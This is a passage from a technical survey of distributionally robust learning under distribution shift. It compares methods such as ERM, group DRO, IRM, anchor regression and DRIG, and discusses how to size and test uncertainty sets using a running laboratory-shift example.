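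Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in *When Shifts Happen*. They prove that adding features that are informative about the target in this way reduces how much the distribution of $Y$ given the features differs between environments. They also compare models on Nastl and Hardt's three kinds of feature set. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy in the training environments, then in new ones.

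| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2, 69.9 | 84.8, 76.7 | 85.2, 77.0 |
| Neural network, ERM | 80.5, 69.7 | 81.9, 73.8 | 83.6, 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9, 69.6 | 83.8, 73.5 | 78.4, 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9, 61.2 | 68.2, 63.0 | 71.2, 64.9 |
| REx | 54.4, 56.6 | 62.3, 63.5 | 59.7, 63.1 |

With XGBoost, accuracy falls by 11.3 points with causal features and by 8.2 points with all features. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern. Group DRO performs similarly to the ordinary network in new environments, and switching from the network to XGBoost makes more difference than switching to group DRO.

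IRM and REx do much worse, but this is weak evidence against the uncertainty sets behind them. With all features, their accuracy is 12 and 24 points below the ERM network's even in the training environments, where there is no shift. The penalty or difficulties in training may explain this gap as much as the choice of set does. REx is slightly more accurate in new environments than in the training ones, which shows that a poor model can lose little or no accuracy under a shift.

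### Gene perturbations and intensive care

Cell experiments should suit intervention sets better than surveys do, because their environments are actual interventions. Sola and colleagues used a data set in which researchers targeted one gene at a time in human cells with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, and measured gene activity in each cell. Sola and colleagues kept the ten most active genes and predicted the activity of one from the other nine.

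The training data consist of 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells each, in which one of the ten genes is perturbed. The test environments are perturbations of genes outside the ten. These may influence the predicted gene as well as the nine features, so they can violate the causal predictor's assumption that $Y$ keeps its mechanism. DRIG's uncertainty set allows such changes, and the training perturbations cover all ten variables, including $Y$.

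Sola and colleagues compared their nonlinear version of DRIG with neural networks trained by ERM and by IRM, reporting the distribution of squared errors over the test environments and marking the largest. Their method generally had lower errors than both, especially at high $\gamma$, though the improvement levelled off above $\gamma = 10$.

This result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty set. The method also learns its features with an autoencoder, while the methods it is compared with are ordinary networks, and the comparison includes neither anchor regression nor a divergence ball. A sharper test would apply least squares, DRIG and a divergence ball to the same autoencoder features. The data come from one experiment with one type of cell, so they can't show how well the method would work in less orderly environments.

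Shen and colleagues evaluated the original, linear DRIG on single-cell data and intensive-care records. They also developed adaptive versions that use a sample from the test environment. One version chooses the weights of the training environments so that the bound on second moments matches that sample as closely as possible. Another uses many unlabelled test examples and a few labelled ones to choose a whole matrix of weights. Shen and colleagues report that the adaptive versions often predict substantially better than other methods. This advantage may reflect both the causal set and the information about the target, since target information alone improved very different methods in WhyShift.

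Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods may help. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and the other is predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. A new information system resembles the shifted laboratory in the running example, since it can alter the recorded features without changing patients' risk of dying.

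### Where ERM is hard to beat

Researchers had trouble improving on ERM before these studies. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that compares methods for new environments on image data under the same tuning procedure. None of the methods, which included IRM and REx, consistently outperformed ERM. Gardner and colleagues later found much the same for tabular data. This is largely a finding about evaluation, because a method can appear better than ERM if its developers tune it more carefully. ERM may also be hard to improve on because it already learns features that are sufficient for the new environment, as it did in the frozen-feature experiment of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

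Nastl and Hardt offer a theoretical explanation. They argue that if all environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best possible classifier in one is also the best in every other. This is true if the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), but it can fail if they also depend on the target. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with certain features have a disease. If we halve the weight of those who have it, the share falls to 43 per cent, and the best prediction for people with these features changes from ill to healthy. WhyShift often found changes in $Y$ given $X$, including in survey data on income and insurance, so this explanation can cover only some of Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

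*Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (2025) argues that the strong results reported for ERM come mostly from data sets with covariate shift. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this from tabular benchmarks that divide people by sex and race. A model trained on the largest group had nearly the same error on the smallest group as a model trained on that smallest group, so the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ differed little between them. No uncertainty set can improve much on ERM with such data.

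For changes in $Y$ given $X$, the paper proposes domain-informed ERM, which adds information about the environment to each example's features and then trains as usual. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed ordinary pooling on language and vision tasks.

The running example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data come from two hospitals whose laboratories shift $X_2$ by $+1$ and $-1$, and each hospital's average $X_2$ reading, $m$, is added as a feature. Least squares then gives $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2 - \tfrac12m$, which subtracts the laboratory's error. In a new hospital with a shift of 2, the average reading is 2 and the loss is 0.5, lower than for any of the fixed predictors in $X_1$ and $X_2$. Computing $m$ requires only unlabelled readings from the new hospital.

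The correction is right only if the laboratory caused the change in the average reading. If the disease is 2 higher on average, the readings also rise by 2, and the rule subtracts a real difference between patients. The rule's loss is then 4.5, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$.

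## Setting the size of the set and testing it

A radius can allow for sampling error, which arises because a finite sample differs from the distribution it came from, or for a change in the world between training and use. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, so a radius chosen for it should shrink too. But if a laboratory's readings will be 2 units too high next year, that shift will be the same whether we trained on a hundred patients or a million, and we can't determine its size however much data we collect from one environment.

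### How fast a sampling radius shrinks

At small radii, the robust risk over a chi-square ball is the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times its standard deviation. The usual one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit for the expected loss is the sample mean plus $1.645/\sqrt n$ standard deviations. The two agree at $\rho = 2.71/n$, so a radius of order $1/n$ adds a margin of order $n^{-1/2}$ to the loss. A ball that has to contain the true distribution must be larger, but its radius also shrinks as $1/n$. For ten possible outcomes, a 95 per cent confidence region of the kind Ben-Tal and colleagues use has a radius of $16.9/n$.

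With 10,000 patients, $2.71/n$ is 0.00027. In the running example, a chi-square ball of this radius around the training distribution contains shifts in $X_2$ of at most 0.016, much smaller than the shift of 2 in the test case.

For a Wasserstein ball around the sample, the standard radius that contains the true distribution is of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the number of variables. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, trace this guarantee to work by Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn. The rate worsens with dimension because probability has to be moved from the sample points to everywhere the true distribution has mass, and in a unit cube $n$ points leave gaps of about $n^{-1/d}$. With 10,000 points, the gap is about 0.05 in three dimensions and 0.4 in ten. Reducing the gap in ten dimensions to 0.01 would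 take $10^{20}$ points.

A ball can give a bound on the expected loss without containing the true distribution. Blanchet and colleagues require only that the ball contain some distribution with the same optimal parameters as the true one, which allows a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any fixed dimension. Other researchers obtain the same rate, some for linear models and some by bounding the error in the average loss directly.

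Even for sampling error, the choice of confidence level is debatable. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, object that users choose 95 per cent without looking at the data or the loss, and that nothing links this figure to good performance on new data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead tries a grid of radii and counts how often the robust objective is at least as large as the average loss on batches of data. This checks the guarantee that the user relies on, but the result applies to averages over batches of that size, not to the population mean, and batches from the training environment provide no evidence about a new one.

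### A radius for a change in the world

Li and colleagues bound the excess loss in a given target environment, meaning the loss above the best attainable there. For a Wasserstein ball of order 1, the part of their bound that depends on the radius $r$ is

$$L\,\max(W - r,\, 0) + \Lambda_r,$$

where $W$ is the distance between the source and target distributions and $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change with the data. $\Lambda_r$ is the most that the loss of the best source predictor can rise within the ball. The result assumes bounded data and a bounded loss.

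A larger ball reduces the first term and increases the second. Since $\Lambda_r$ grows by at most $L$ per unit of radius, the sum is smallest at $r = W$. Neither term contains the sample size, so more source data do not change this radius or help to find it. Li and colleagues therefore calibrate the radius only after assuming something about the shift, such as its size or direction.

Knowing $W$ exactly would still not guarantee a good predictor, because the smallest bound may not give the smallest loss. In the running example, the Wasserstein ball of radius 1 gave a lower loss at the shift of 2 than the ball of radius 2, although only the larger ball contains that shift. This theorem does not cover the example, because the example has squared loss and unbounded data.

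### Measuring past shifts

If we have records from several environments, we can measure how much the environments differ and assume that future ones will differ by similar amounts. For data in time order, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures how far each outcome falls from its forecast and sets the radius near a high quantile of these errors, given current conditions.

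A single distance gives the same weight to shifts in $X_1$, which don't change the loss of least squares, as to shifts in $X_2$. The largest past distance also predicts the largest future one poorly. If three past shifts and the next one are equally likely to fall in any order of size, the next one will be the largest with probability one quarter.

In anchor regression, $\gamma$ is a multiple of the mean squared past shift, so the largest shift allowed in any direction is $\sqrt\gamma$ times the root mean square of past shifts in that direction. If the shifts are normal with mean zero, $\gamma = 1$ covers 68 per cent of them in any one direction and $\gamma = 6.6$ covers 99 per cent. These percentages are wrong when a few environments have much larger shifts than the rest.

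Small environments weaken the penalty because the squared average residual in each one contains sampling noise, so the penalty partly penalizes ordinary variance. Londschien shows that when every environment has $n_e$ examples, the effective value of $\gamma$ cannot exceed $n_e$. With ten patients per hospital, a nominal $\gamma$ of 10 has an effective value of about 5.3.

Suppose that three past laboratories shifted $X_2$ by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and that nothing else in the running example changed. The mean squared shift is $(0.25 + 1 + 2.25)/3 \approx 1.17$. We choose $s = 1.5^2 = 2.25$ to cover the largest past shift, so $\gamma \approx 1.93$. The weight on $X_2$ is $1/(2+s) = 1/4.25$, so the predictor is $0.765X_1 + 0.235X_2$, with a robust risk of 0.765.

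| Limit $s$ on the mean squared shift | $\gamma$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Loss, no shift | Loss, shift of 2 | Loss, shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.17 (past mean square) | 1 | 0.316 | 0.568 | 0.967 | 2.163 |
| 2.25 (largest past shift) | 1.93 | 0.235 | 0.640 | 0.862 | 1.526 |
| 9 (twice the largest past shift) | 7.71 | 0.091 | 0.835 | 0.868 | 0.967 |
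| no limit (causal predictor) | $\infty$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor with $s = 2.25$ beats both least squares and the causal predictor at a shift of 2, although no past laboratory had a shift that large. At a shift of 4, it is much better than least squares but worse than the causal predictor. It is worse than least squares at shifts below 0.85 and worse than the causal predictor at shifts above 2.55.

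At a shift of 2, the losses for $s = 2.25$ and $s = 9$ are almost equal, so a moderate error in the size of the set adds little loss. An error about which variable will move adds far more. If the disease itself rises by 2 and the laboratory stays the same, a larger set makes the predictor worse. Least squares then has a loss of 1.5, while the predictors for $s = 2.25$ and $s = 9$ have losses of 2.98 and 4.14.

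### Leaving out one environment at a time

We can also choose the size by imitating deployment. For each candidate size, we fit the predictor on all environments except one, measure its loss on the one left out, and repeat until each environment has been left out once. Ordinary cross-validation does not imitate deployment because it shuffles the data before splitting it, so every part contains the same mixture of environments. Gotoh and colleagues make a related criticism of choosing the radius by resampling to minimise the estimated average loss. This ignores how sensitive that average is to errors in the distribution, so the result is likely to be too fragile.

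The size we choose depends on how we combine the held-out losses. With the three past laboratories, minimizing the average loss gives $s = 1.17$, which is equivalent to pooled least squares, while minimizing the maximum loss gives $s = 2.25$. Neither rule can select a size that protects against shifts larger than any in the data unless we add a margin.

Three environments also give a very noisy estimate of $\gamma$, because the mean squared shift depends on which laboratory is left out. Without the laboratory that shifted by 1.5, the mean squared shift of the other two is 0.625, and the best $\gamma$ for the missing laboratory is 3.6. The best $\gamma$ is 0.8 when the missing laboratory is the one that shifted by 1, and 0.15 when it is the one that shifted by 0.5. The method assumes that the next environment will differ from the past ones roughly as much as they differ from each other, and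 we cannot test that assumption with only a handful of environments.

### A small sample from the target

Sometimes data from the new environment arrive before the predictor is used there, and the features usually come first. Shen and colleagues give the example of predicting heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care. A new hospital can immediately supply the features of many patients, but outcomes for only a few.

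Their method DRIG-A uses such data to choose $\gamma$ and the environment weights $\omega_e$. Let $G_e$ be the matrix of second moments of the features and the target in environment $e$, and write $\tilde\omega_e = \gamma\omega_e$. DRIG is least squares for data with the second moments

$$J = G_0 + \sum_e \tilde\omega_e\,(G_e - G_0).$$

DRIG-A picks non-negative $\tilde\omega_e$ that bring $J$ as close as possible to the second moments estimated in the target. It weights the feature entries in proportion to the number of unlabelled examples, and those involving $Y$ in proportion to the number of labelled ones. The method also works without labels.

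Suppose the training data come from the usual laboratory and one that shifts $X_2$ by 1, and the target laboratory shifts it by 2. The mean of $X_2^2$ is 3 in the usual laboratory, 4 in the shifted one and 7 in the target. Unlabelled readings are enough to find the right size, because matching these means requires only $3 + \tilde\omega = 7$, so $\gamma = 4$. DRIG then returns $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$, with loss 0.833.

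Unlabelled data were enough only because the shift was in the laboratory. If the disease is 2 higher in the target instead, the second moments of the features are the same, and DRIG-A without labels again gives $\gamma = 4$. The loss is then 3.5, compared with 1.5 for least squares. A few labelled patients would reveal the problem, because the mean of $X_2Y$ is 6 here instead of 2, and no choice of $\gamma$ changes that entry of $J$.

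With few environments and many variables, DRIG-A may have too few weights to match the target. DRIG-A+ therefore replaces $\gamma$ with a matrix that rescales the features, estimated from unlabelled data, and a single number that rescales $Y$, estimated from labelled data. Shen and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the variance of the product $XY$, DRIG-A+ has a lower expected test loss than least squares fitted to the target sample when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labelled ones are scarce. They do not know when the difference is large. DRIG-A+ also generally does not recover the causal coefficients, even where DRIG would.

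On the single-cell data, both adaptive methods had lower errors than every method that used only training data, even with relatively few labelled cells. The advantage of DRIG-A+ over least squares on the target sample shrank as the number of labelled cells grew.

### Limits on a named variable

An expert who can't interpret a divergence of 0.15 may still know that a group of patients who make up 10 per cent of the training data will never exceed 30 per cent in any hospital that uses the model. The group's weight can then at most triple, which means setting $\alpha = \tfrac13$ in RISe if only the distribution of group membership may change. If the average loss is 3 in the group and 1 elsewhere, the training loss is 1.2 and the robust risk is 1.6.

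*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) turns similar judgements into transport costs. For a numerical feature, the user states a range $\pm u$ and the probability $q$ that a shift stays within it. If shifts follow a Laplace distribution centred at zero, the cost per unit moved is $-\ln(1-q)/u$. A user who is 90 per cent sure that the laboratory reading will shift by at most 2, and 99 per cent sure that the risk factor will shift by at most 0.1, gives $X_2$ a cost of 1.15 and $X_1$ a cost of 46. The resulting ball extends much further along $X_2$ than along $X_1$. In the paper's experiments, the method still performed well when the estimates were imprecise.

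These limits can make a set much smaller than a plain ball, but they protect only against the changes the expert thought of. A correct limit on the share of a patient group provides no protection if the new hospital also treats that group differently.

### Uncertainty sets for bandits

*Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) derives both the form and the size of the set from past environments. In a bandit problem, the worst case is a policy's lowest expected reward. The method builds the set in four steps.

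1. Estimate a causal graph from the data, adding background knowledge, such as the fact that voting today cannot affect an earlier election.
2. Test each variable's mechanism for differences between data sets, and model only the mechanisms that differ.
3. Fit linear structural equations to each subset of the training data. The smallest and largest fitted values of each coefficient and intercept become its limits, and similar limits apply to the mean and spread of the noise.
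4. Use a standard optimiser to find the values within these limits that give the lowest average reward.

To learn a policy, the method first finds the worst case in the uncertainty set and then optimises the policy against it. Users can add other limits, for example that age is never negative.

Avery and colleagues compared the structural method with KL balls whose radius they set from distances between training subsets. The largest KL divergence between subsets was 2.25 in their synthetic data and 0.13 in data on voters from different cities in Michigan. Rewards in the synthetic data lay between 0 and 1, but when the researchers did not impose those limits, the KL ball gave a worst-case reward of −86 for a random policy. A variant with separate radii for features and rewards gave −35. The structural method came very close to the true worst case, and even with a misspecified graph it was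 the second most accurate. On the voting data, the shifts were smaller and the methods differed less.

The synthetic test favours the structural method, because Avery and colleagues built the test environments from shifts no larger than those in training. Shifts in real environments may be larger. If all orderings by size of the shifts in the three past laboratories and the next one are equally likely, the next shift has a one-half chance of falling outside the past range of 0.5 to 1.5. Both the usual laboratory and the shift of 2 lie outside it. The structural method also lets every variable take its worst value at once, which may be as implausible as some of the distributions in a KL ball.

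### Plotting average loss against sensitivity

Gotoh and colleagues suggest choosing the set's size by its consequences rather than by forecasting the shift. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case cost rises when the set starts to grow. For a smooth $f$-divergence, this rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. The user solves the robust problem at many radii, plots average cost against sensitivity, and picks a point on the curve.

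Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a shop that buys stock at 2 per unit, sells it at 10, and loses another 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand is usually around 10 but occasionally around 100. Minimising the average cost over 100 simulated demands gives an order of 24 units. A small chi-square ball lowers the sensitivity from 211 to 190, but also lowers the expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3. They say that no point on the curve is the correct one.

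The type of set matters as much as its size. A large chi-square ball raises the order to 44, but a set that caps the density ratio at 1.45 lowers it to 18. When the cap is close to 1, the worst case removes probability only from the cheapest outcomes. The solution therefore brings the average cost closer to the lowest possible one but lengthens the tail of large losses.

In the running example, the curve for a chi-square ball has only one useful point, because least squares minimises both the mean and the standard deviation of the loss. Shifts in $X_2$ do involve a trade-off between training loss and sensitivity, where the sensitivity $b^2$ is the rise in loss per unit of mean squared shift. Moving from least squares to $s = 1.17$ raises the training loss by 0.068 and lowers the sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.10. Moving from $s = 9$ to the causal predictor raises the training loss by 0.165 and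 removes the remaining sensitivity, which is only 0.008. The curve doesn't show whether the next shift will be 1 or 10, so it could be a mistake to stop before the causal predictor, as someone looking at the curve probably would.

Li and colleagues compare distributionally robust learning with robust satisficing, in which the user chooses an acceptable loss. The method minimises the rate at which the loss can exceed this level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. For shifts in $X_2$, an acceptable training loss of 0.75 gives the predictor $0.854X_1 + 0.146X_2$. Li and colleagues find that setting a radius works better when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

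### Testing without tuning on the test environment

All these choices are easy to get right in hindsight. If we tune $s$ on a hospital with a shift of 4, we choose $s = 16$ and report a loss of 0.944, but we would not have chosen that value from the past shifts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The comparison is also unfair to simpler methods, because we could use the same labels to fit least squares with an intercept, which would correct the readings and reach a loss of 0.5.

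Less obvious choices have a similar effect. In the single-cell study, Shen and colleagues evaluated DRIG on the 50 of several hundred test environments where least squares on the unperturbed cells did worst. This is a sensible way to find large shifts, but it exaggerates DRIG's advantage over least squares. Within these environments, the worst error fell as $\gamma$ rose and changed little once $\gamma$ exceeded 5, which agrees with the flat region in the table above. Shen and colleagues warn that $\gamma$ can still matter a great deal for particular environments. In their intensive-care study, DRIG also beat anchor regression and group DRO, but the test hospital supplied only 67 patients.

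Londschien trained on six million New York taxi trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and tested on April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the loss in the worst tenth of zones while keeping the average loss similar. However, he matched the settings by their average loss in April, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have found these better settings in July. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* reports that values of $\gamma$ above 1 lowered the squared error by around 1 per cent on four new data sets and 3 per cent on one from a children's hospital. A poorly chosen $\gamma$ could eliminate gains this small.

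A stricter test fixes the size first, then checks the guarantee in an environment that wasn't used to choose it. Suppose three laboratories with shifts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 opened in that order. After the first two, a set that covers the largest past shift has $s = 1$ and a robust risk of 0.667. The loss in the third laboratory is 0.806, so the guarantee fails. A set that covers twice the largest past shift has $s = 4$ and a robust risk of 0.833. The loss in the third laboratory is then 0.785, so the guarantee holds there.
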